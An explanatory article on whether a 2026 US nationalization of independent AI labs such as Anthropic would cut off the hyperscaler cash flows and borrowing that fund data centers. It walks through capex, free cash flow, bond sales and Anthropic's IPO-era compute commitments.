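# Whether nationalizing AI labs would reach the hyperscaler cash flows that fund compute

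## The companies, the money and what a takeover could mean

Nationalization means taking a private company into state ownership or control. In 2026 American politicians and writers argued about nationalizing the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Those developers need compute, meaning the chips that train and run the models and the data centers and power those chips require. They rent much of it from hyperscalers, the companies that build computing capacity on the largest scale, here Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta. A government can therefore take over an AI developer without taking over the company that buys the machines the developer uses.

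If the United States government took over Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Amazon would still pay from its own funds to build the next data center meant to run Claude, provided Amazon owned the building. Anthropic starts paying rent only when Amazon hands over working machines. No contract determines whether Amazon would order another building after that one.

Anthropic is a convenient case because outsiders can now follow its money in some detail. To list on the Nasdaq, the company had to publish the main terms of its compute contracts. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, a day before trading was due to start, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

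### Cash, spending and promises

Harbor, a small company invented to explain the accounting, runs a local advertising site and rents out computers. In its first year, customers pay it $70 million for advertisements and $30 million for computer time, a total of $100 million. Wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs take $60 million. The remaining $40 million is Harbor's operating cash flow. Harbor then spends $30 million on a hall full of servers. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. The $10 million left after capex is Harbor's free cash flow.

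In the second year Harbor takes in the same amount but builds faster.

| Harbor, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from customers | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | 60 | 60 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 40 |
| Capital expenditure | 30 | 55 |
| Free cash flow | 10 | −15 |

Nothing has gone wrong with the business. Harbor just has to find $15 million from savings, lenders or buyers of new shares.

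Harbor built faster because an AI lab called Finch signed a contract to rent $50 million of computing over five years, starting when the new hall opens. That $50 million goes into Harbor's backlog, the total value of signed contracts that it has not yet turned into revenue (company accounts list it as "remaining performance obligations"). Signing the contract brings in no cash, but Harbor can show the contract to a bank. The contract is worth more to the bank if it includes a minimum commitment, an amount Finch must pay over the contract's life whether or not it uses the machines.

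If the government took over Finch and did not make its payments to Harbor, Harbor's backlog would fall by $50 million. Its $40 million of operating cash flow would still arrive, because the advertisers would carry on as before and Finch had not begun to pay. Harbor could still afford a hall, but it would have lost the tenant and quite possibly the loan that covered the last $15 million. Arguments about nationalization can easily confuse having the money to build with having a reason to build.

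### Independent labs and in-house labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, meaning that neither is a division of a hyperscaler. Each has its own shares, accounts and board. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are in-house labs, which are part of a larger company and draw on its budget. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to seize, so the state would have to take Alphabet or force it to give up the division. A lab-only takeover, in which the state takes the independent labs and leaves the hyperscalers in private hands, would therefore leave a good part of frontier AI private. Google and Meta would keep their labs, though Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both independent labs began among developers who feared what those two companies would do with the technology.

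Calling an AI lab "independent" describes its corporate form and little else. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic, own a large part of it, sell AI that competes with it, and resell its models.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276 billion with three cloud companies, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which takes its figures from the prospectus that Anthropic amended on 2 November. The minimums are $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Spread evenly over the years, they come to roughly $34 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The Microsoft contract is a little looser,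 since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic also earns revenue through the cloud companies. Their marketplaces, the online catalogs through which they sell other firms' software, supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's holding at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon also kept some convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its holding to 23.8%. Lichtenberg values the cloud companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at the listing price. Amazon cannot use its stake to pay for construction until it sells the shares or borrows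 against them.

A takeover of Anthropic would affect a company like Google in several ways, because Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it. Google could lose a customer and an investment, but its competitor might also become weaker.

### What counts as a takeover

Under full ownership, the simplest form of nationalization, the state holds all the shares, appoints the board, keeps the profits and covers the losses. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. That condition matters because a lab that investors have abandoned may be unable to pay the hyperscalers for compute, so the state would take over just as the hyperscalers had begun to worry about getting paid.

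A partial stake makes the government one shareholder among others. Washington already holds such stakes routinely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) notes that its deal with the chipmaker Intel was for 10%. A stake brings a share of any dividends, but whether it brings any say in the company depends on the type of share. Anthropic is an extreme example. Under the structure set out in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders'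 share carries any claim on profits. Business partners mostly hold shares with full economic rights but no votes. Those shares generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a government that bought out Amazon would get votes, but the founders could still outvote it.

The state can also control a company without owning it. A "golden share", for example, gives its holder special powers out of proportion to its value. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, cites the special stake that the Trump administration used to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Regulation can also give the state control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, sketches an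 escalation that begins with compulsory reporting and model evaluations. The government would then require permission for some training runs and releases. Later it would make development classified and direct who gets computing capacity, and it would seize labs only as a last step, if at all.

The law mentioned most often in discussions of a takeover is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put national-security orders ahead of a company's other customers. In late 2025 the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposed using it against AI infrastructure as well as AI companies, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He acknowledged the obstacles. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the act that let presidents requisition property.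 Even a better statute would leave an economic limit, because the government can get priority use of a data center only if someone has built it.

People who agree that "soft" nationalization is under way may mean different things by it. Thierer uses the term for equity stakes and profit-sharing, while The Cairo Review uses it for growing state oversight of labs that stay privately owned.

### Two answers about the next data center

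One answer is that taking over only the labs would leave the spending intact, because other companies, such as Amazon and Google, order the chips and put up the buildings. Much of their cash comes from shoppers, advertisers and corporate cloud customers, few of whom would change their habits because Anthropic had a new owner. Anthropic's contracts would presumably pass to the state along with the company, and Anthropic cannot cancel the one with Amazon unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With the Treasury behind it, Anthropic might even look like a safer customer than it does now. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's and Google's in-house labs would also still need as many machines as before.

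The opposing answer is that a shock to the labs would disrupt the hyperscalers' plans, because the labs have become their largest customers. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's contract with Anthropic alone equals about 19% of the entire backlog of Amazon's cloud division. Anthropic has signed for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure altogether. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet these commitments because its revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, and it can sell more shares. Full nationalization would end the share sales, and it could also slow growth if researchers or corporate customers left. Congress might then have to fund the compute contracts, and a hyperscaler deciding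 what to build for 2029 would have to guess at future federal budgets. It might also worry about being nationalized itself. In June, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made a more general version of this point when it warned that government investment in AI companies risks disrupting private investment.

The two answers hardly differ on Tuesday's bill. They differ more over the following years, and that disagreement depends on questions that can be at least partly checked: how much of the hyperscalers' capex their own operating cash flow covers, how much of the planned capacity is intended for an independent lab, who else would rent it, and whether the state would honor the minimums. Harbor can easily absorb the loss of Finch if its building program is $30 million, but at $55 million it probably has to cut back to what it can fund itself.

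### The argument in 2026

On 5 June President Trump told reporters about a possible arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Ma cites a NOTUS report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched Trump the idea of a government stake in early 2025 and had discussed it with senior officials in the weeks before Trump's remarks. The talks were about shares that the companies would hand over voluntarily. Industry sources guessed at 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), and the R Street Institute puts OpenAI's own offer at 5%, compared with 50% in Senator Bernie Sanders' bill. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that some of the leading companies were surprised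 to hear they were in talks at all. On 30 October Ackerman (2026) went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not hold. Readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He treats nationalization as a question of sovereignty and barely considers the financing. But Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's owners, so confiscation on his terms would take a very large asset from the same companies that the state would then need to keep building computing capacity.

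Thierer objects to every version of state ownership, including the voluntary stakes. He argues that it would replace competition with political choice, reward companies for pleasing officials, weaken the United States against foreign rivals and give the government influence over what models may say. His point about foreign rivals is the one that bears on the data centers. He credits private capital spending on AI with lifting American growth and expects state direction to undermine private investment, but he does not estimate how much would be lost or separate the labs' investment from the hyperscalers'. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned instead of a "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI with power over what people read and how officials treat them. His objection concerns what the state would do with the models, so one can accept it and still expect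 Amazon to keep building data centers.

Choosing between the two answers takes several steps. The first is to find out which businesses pay for the data centers and how much the hyperscalers borrow, because this shows what a takeover would interrupt. The next is to list what the state would receive with a lab, including its contracts and debts. Both are needed to measure how far the hyperscalers rely on the labs, and then to predict whether they would keep building, fill the space themselves or cut back. The last step is to consider stronger measures, including a law that splits the hyperscalers' AI businesses from the rest and other ways a government might reach the money itself, from taxes to outright purchase.

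## Tracing the cash that pays for the data centers

Readers can trace a hyperscaler's spending through its cash flow statement, which records money moving in and out of the company. When free cash flow is negative, the financing lines further down list the loans and share sales that covered the gap. The company paid any remainder out of savings.

In the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), Alphabet's businesses brought in $42.3 billion of operating cash, and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same three months, which covered the gap. A year earlier, it had been buying back its own shares.

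The $41.1 billion Alphabet raised was more than four times the gap, so most of it must have been for future bills. The company has kept its 2026 capex plan at $195–205 billion, and to reach that it has to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter.

### The four companies side by side

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex planned for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
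| Alphabet, third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta, third quarter | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft, third quarter | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Amazon, twelve months to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 220 |
| All four | | | | 720–740 |

Amazon's row covers a whole year because Amazon (2026) reports its headline cash flow figures for that period, and its capex is the difference between the two cash flow figures. Meta's operating cash flow is calculated from the capex and free cash flow reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The Microsoft figures come from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), and the plans for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard of the four companies' spending.

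For every dollar of capex, Alphabet's businesses generated 82 cents of cash, Meta's 94 cents, Amazon's 80 cents and Microsoft's $1.47. Microsoft's surplus is shrinking, though, because its capex has more than doubled in a year and it expects to spend over $50 billion in the last three months of 2026.

The capex column mixes several definitions. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase. The company records the machine as its own on the first day and pays for it over several years. Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for the quarter, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. That is almost $6 billion more than the cash that left the company, and finance leases probably explain most of the difference. Meta's 2026 plan includes the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI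 Gains* (2026). Amazon states its $220 billion plan in cash, but the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald gives for its third quarter includes finance leases.

The $720–740 billion total combines figures that are not quite comparable. The mismatch is too small to change the argument about nationalization, but it could easily affect whether a company as close to zero as Meta appears positive or negative.

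Amazon's spending also covers much besides AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the $220 billion includes robots and satellites. A retailer of that size is also always building warehouses. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald writes 73%. If AWS's share stayed at 65% all year, it would get about $143 billion of the $220 billion, and some of that would go to computers that run ordinary websites and databases. Treating all $220 billion as AI spending therefore overstates it by a third or more.

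### Which businesses earn the money

Large companies divide their accounts into segments and publish an operating profit for each, meaning sales minus running costs, before interest and tax. These figures are the closest outsiders can get to seeing where the money comes from.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Sales | Operating profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Services (search, YouTube and other consumer products) | 96.3 | 39.2 |
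| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Meta, whole company | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| Microsoft, Agents and Infra | 76.8 | 40.6 |
| Microsoft, Devices and Consumer | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 17.8 |
| Amazon, North America | 112.9 | 8.7 |
| Amazon, International | 43.1 | 1.6 |

Meta is the simplest case. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta (2026) reported an operating profit of $13.0 billion, which would have been $22.9 billion without a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users.

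Alphabet depends on advertising too, but less than it used to. Google Cloud's profit tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Services still earned three and a half times as much as Google Cloud, but its growth is slowing. Search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter, after 17% in the second and 19% in the first. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) cites Alphabet's quarterly filing, which shows that clicks on its search ads and other properties rose 8% in the quarter, against 11% for the year so far. Over the same year, Alphabet's quarterly capex grew by 114%, much faster than its search revenue.

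Microsoft cut its reporting segments from three to two this quarter, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, which makes its cash harder to trace. The larger segment, Agents and Infra, combines the Azure cloud with Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office programs such as Word and Excel. It made $40.6 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, out of the $45.9 billion in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Azure's revenue is public, at $33.2 billion in Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), but its profit is not, so outsiders can only guess how far office software subsidizes the chips in Azure's data centers.

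At Amazon, AWS made 63% of the operating profit on 23% of the sales. The North American and International segments, which are mostly retail, made $10.3 billion on sales of $156 billion. Those segments include Amazon's advertising business, which took in $19.6 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon does not publish its profit from advertising. But if a little over half of that revenue is profit, which is plausible for a business that sells space on pages Amazon already runs, the rest of the two segments makes no profit. The money these segments contribute to data centers may therefore come mainly from advertising.

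### Profit is not cash

A segment can report a high profit in a quarter when the company is running out of cash, mainly because of depreciation. Suppose Harbor's servers last six years. Accounting rules spread the price of a machine over its working life, so the $30 million Harbor spent in its first year reduces its profit by only $5 million a year. The $55 million it spent in the second year reduces annual profit by about another $9 million. Harbor would therefore report a second-year profit of about $26 million before interest and tax, even though it was $15 million short of cash that year.

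Alphabet is in the same position on a much larger scale. It charged $8.4 billion of depreciation against its third-quarter profit while spending $51.4 billion on new property and equipment. The rest of that spending will reduce profits over the coming years. About 65% of its technical infrastructure spending went on servers and networking gear, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, parts of which should last up to forty years.

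Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% from a year earlier, but its operating cash flow fell 13%. Rijo traces most of the difference to working capital, the money tied up in inventory, unpaid invoices and similar items. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas it had released $3.8 billion a year earlier. Part of that went into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs), and it has to pay for the parts before customers pay for the systems.

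Alphabet's free cash flow makes its quarter look a little worse than it was, because it includes a $5.2 billion European fine over conduct involving its Android phone software. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion. Also excluding the $3.2 billion Alphabet put into inventory that quarter would have brought it close to breaking even. Meta's profit makes its quarter look much worse than it was, because the company immediately took a charge of about $10 billion for the settlement but will pay the states over the next decade, so it has not yet paid most of the cash.

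Net income is an even worse guide because it includes changes in the value of shares the company owns. Amazon's net income fell partly because the previous year's figure had included $9.5 billion of gains on its investments in Anthropic. Alphabet's fell largely because of an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings. Almost none of these gains and losses affected the cash available to buy servers.

No hyperscaler publishes a full cash flow statement for a segment, so outsiders can't calculate how much cash Google Cloud has left after capex. A rough check is possible for AWS, whose capex of $51.1 billion in the third quarter exceeded its sales of $46.0 billion. Some of the equipment may be on finance leases, which would delay the payments, but the quarter's sales could not have covered a building program of that size even if AWS had no operating costs. AWS is the most profitable part of Amazon,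 yet it needs money from the rest of the company, or from outside it, to grow at this pace.

### Whether profits still pay for compute

Until very recently, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers out of profits from other businesses, with plenty to spare. People who expect a lab-only takeover to leave the data centers alone usually assume that they still do. Ehsan adds Oracle, another large builder of data centers, to the four companies and finds that, in data going back to 2011, their combined capex had never exceeded their operating cash flow until the first nine months of 2026, when the five spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion.

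Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of the four alone at $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025. It fell to $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026 and $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Amazon and Alphabet accounted for about three-quarters of the fall over the year, with Amazon going from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion and Alphabet from roughly $73 billion to $19.7 billion.

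This happened because spending grew faster than operating cash flow, not because the old businesses declined. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% over the year, up nearly $38 billion to $168.3 billion, while its spending on property and equipment rose by nearly $95 billion. The five companies' combined operating cash flow for the nine months was a record.

The premise that hyperscaler cash flows fund compute is still mostly true. Operating cash covered about 97% of what the five companies spent over the nine months, and over a full year the four still had money left after capex. But the combined figures make the funding look stronger than it is, because Microsoft's surplus does not buy servers for Amazon. The remaining few percent also matter more than their size suggests, because they pay for the latest increase in spending rather than the part the companies could comfortably afford two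 years ago.

The hyperscalers' older businesses could fund a very large building program by themselves. A takeover of Anthropic or OpenAI might interrupt the funding beyond that, which is available only while lenders and shareholders expect good returns.

If all outside finance stopped and nothing else changed, Alphabet would have to cut its quarterly capex from $51.4 billion to about $42 billion or draw on its savings. Capex of $42 billion would still be well above the $35.7 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026. The cut would be far deeper relative to its plan for the fourth quarter.

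### Loans, leases and new shares

Before they borrowed heavily, the companies cut payouts to shareholders. Ehsan's five companies spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion in the same period of 2025. Buybacks are easy to cut because doing so requires no lender and breaks no promise. The cut freed $68 billion, but further cuts can free little more. Dividends came to another $37 billion, and companies are usually reluctant to reduce those.

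The hyperscalers are also borrowing in the bond market. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, and Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Microsoft had free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the quarter just ended, so it was presumably borrowing for future spending. Meta plans a new class of stock and is moving money out of its loss-making virtual reality business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Selling new shares raises less money when the share price is low, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published these results.

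Unlike finance tied to a particular site, these bonds and shares are claims on the whole company. A lender to Alphabet can expect repayment from search ad revenue even if an AI data center stands empty, so a lab's troubles need not prevent such a loan.

Meta has data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20% of them and has committed to put in 20% of the money, or about $8 billion. The other $33 billion or so has to come from elsewhere. This arrangement keeps most of the construction cost out of Meta's capex today and turns it into rent, which Meta will pay once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. Lenders have to think much harder about who will own the tenant in 2029 when it is an AI lab rather than a hyperscaler with a large advertising income.

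Alphabet also uses its own credit to help others build. Its quarterly filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, under which Alphabet pays if the tenant doesn't. None of that appears in capex or free cash flow unless a tenant fails to pay. If a nationalized lab were the tenant and the government refused to pay the rent, Alphabet could have to cover it.

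The same filing shows that Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Some of them run past 2031, and together they equal about five years of Alphabet's recent operating cash flow. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet begun.

These commitments are not debt in the ordinary sense, and they do not add to the capex plan. The price of a server on order becomes capex when the server arrives, so adding the $924 billion to future capex would count that server twice. A video contract will never become capex, and chips that Alphabet resells in TPU systems will pass through inventory instead. The commitments would still make it hard for Alphabet to stop spending quickly, because chips already on order would be on their way even if a takeover of a lab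 destroyed some of the demand next spring.

S&P Global Ratings, which rates how likely companies are to repay their debts, expects the reliance on outside money to last. It expects capex at six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027 (Gibson, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, 2026). It forecasts that the group's combined free cash flow will be negative in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover until 2029 (界面新闻, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*, 2026). The group's figures are not a forecast for Microsoft, because they include Oracle, which has a much weaker balance sheet than the others and whose rating S&P cut in July to the lowest investment grade.

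The companies vary greatly in how much more they can borrow before their credit ratings are threatened. 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* summarizes a later report in which S&P calculated that limit for each company, counting debt and similar obligations. Alphabet has ample room. Microsoft's very high rating would be in danger if it owed more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Amazon could come under pressure around 2027 if its profits don't grow or its spending doesn't slow. Losing a top rating would make borrowing somewhat more expensive for Amazon but wouldn't shut it out of the market.

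S&P also noted that none of the six had quantified its return from AI investment. The agency therefore bases its ratings on the assumption that the spending will eventually pay off.

Mark Habib, who covers the sector at S&P, said in October that the biggest technology companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than they have disclosed, but Jones (2026) reports in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* that Habib saw no need to change any ratings yet. Habib thinks many of the undisclosed liabilities are implicit guarantees that large companies give to data center projects and smaller AI firms, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). He could not estimate the total. If he is right, the hyperscalers depend more on outside funding, and on the financial health of the AI firms around them, than their published free cash flow suggests.

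### How much AI compute the four companies own

Spending figures give a rough but useful estimate of who owns the world's AI compute. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which is about three-quarters of the $1.3 trillion that S&P expects from its group of six.

The many other buyers include specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese technology firms, governments, and labs that build their own data centers. If these buyers spent a total of $200 billion in 2027, the four would still account for two-thirds of world spending. To push the four below half, the others would have to spend about $700 billion, which seems unlikely because it is nearly as much as the four plan to spend in 2026. A fair guess is that the four account for between half and three-quarters of new capacity.

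The guess could be too high or too low. Amazon's spending on warehouses inflates the four companies' share. But Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips and may well get more computing per dollar than a company that buys everything from Nvidia. New spending also differs from the stock of machines already running, although spending has grown so quickly (the four companies' third-quarter capex was up 84% from a year earlier) that recent purchases must make up much of that stock.

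The company that owns a machine is not always the one that uses it. Amazon lists both OpenAI and Meta among the customers that signed new agreements with AWS in the latest quarter, so Meta, itself a hyperscaler, is now renting from another. Microsoft also relies on outside capacity, and it cut its capex plan for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity it expected from third parties was delayed. A count of chips by owner would credit Amazon with machines that OpenAI runs, and could leave machines that Microsoft relies on out of Microsoft's total. For a government, the owner matters more than the user, because the owner decides whether to order the next batch.

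The equipment in AI data centers will need replacing fairly soon. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years. Even a government that seized every AI data center in the country would have to replace the machines early in the next decade, and it would need something like the hyperscalers' cash flow to do it.

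## Listing what the state would get by taking a lab

A state that took over Anthropic would get its large cash reserves, its customers and the Claude models, but few of the machines the company runs on. It would also take on contracts to spend several times that cash on buying or renting computing capacity, largely from companies that a lab-only takeover would leave in private hands.

Anthropic published four versions of its prospectus between 26 October and 17 November 2026, and the figures changed between them. The October version had accounts only to the end of June and left the total for compute commitments blank, so readers calculated their own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542–567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) included leased chips and put it at as much as $750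 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Only these last two totals are directly comparable, and they differ by about $5.5 billion.

| Anthropic | $ billion | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.9 | 2 November version |
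| Unused credit, 30 September | 14.8 | 2 November version |
| New money from the listing, before fees | 117.6 | Announcement of 20 November |
| Revenue, third quarter | 17.0 | 2 November version |
| Future revenue under contract, June | 10.8 | 26 October version |
| Purchases and leases, total to 2045 | 900.9 | 10 November version |
| Of which due by September 2027 | 70.7 | 10 November version |
| Of which due by the end of 2030 | 451.6 | 10 November version |

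### The cash

The listing nearly doubled Anthropic's cash. The company received $91.6 billion from the public sale, up from the $81.3 billion first reported because the banks used their option to buy extra shares, and another $26.0 billion from seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Added to the September figure, that makes about $249.5 billion, ignoring fees and whatever the business has earned or spent since.

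By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion of it. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing convertible notes as its share price rose, which took no cash out of the company.

The sum is still too small to replace the hyperscalers' spending for even a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, or $70 billion a month, counting finance leases at Amazon and Microsoft. All of Anthropic's cash in September would have paid for a little under two months of that, and the larger amount after the listing would pay for about three and a half. The state could also spend the money only once, and Anthropic needs it for rent.

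### Customers, models and staff

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn says many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. That is why future revenue under contract was only $10.8 billion in June. The state would also take on Anthropic's own payment commitments, which are more than 80 times that amount.

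This is a normal way to sell software, and it has worked very well so far, but it makes the revenue sensitive to a change of owner. A foreign bank that sends Claude its internal documents might reconsider if the US government owned Anthropic, though how many customers would leave is a guess.

The models are easier to take because they are files, but they go out of date quickly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which comes to about $9 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of that. The rest, nearly three-quarters of the bill, presumably went mostly to research and training. A state content to run today's Claude could manage with far less computing capacity, but its model would soon be outdated, and it would still owe the minimum payments on capacity it no longer wanted.

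The state would also get the software that Anthropic uses to spread its work across four kinds of chip and several clouds, which Forlini reports took years to build. With it, the state could move some work away from a supplier that became difficult.

The staff can resign. Anthropic gives employees a special class of voting stock that disappears if the holder joins a rival, according to contracts filed with the October prospectus (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). That stock carries no claim on profits, so it is a weak reason to stay. Ordinary shares are a stronger reason, but a takeover would remove it. Researchers would have plenty of money and no further stake in the company if the Treasury bought their shares, and even less reason to stay if the state confiscated them.

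### What Anthropic has to pay, and when it can stop

The $900.9 billion runs to 2045, so the yearly bills matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts $70.7 billion of it in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves $380.9 billion for the three and a quarter years from October 2027, or about $117 billion a year on average. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than 70% to cover computing alone.

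The best-known contracts are with the three big clouds and with SpaceX, whose AI division also develops models of its own.

| Supplier | $ billion | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
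| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The amounts Sean lists for the three clouds come from the 2 November version, which raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion a week earlier. The SpaceX terms come from the October version.

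If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the remaining $20 billion of its commitment, subject to some adjustments. A state owner that wanted to slow AI development, for example, would still have to pay Amazon for computing it didn't use.

The minimums give the state much less power to make Microsoft build. If Microsoft delivered late or stopped building, Anthropic could cancel the missing blocks and save the rent. It might also sue, or end the whole contract if the delay counted as a serious breach. None of these remedies would produce the data center or speed up its construction.

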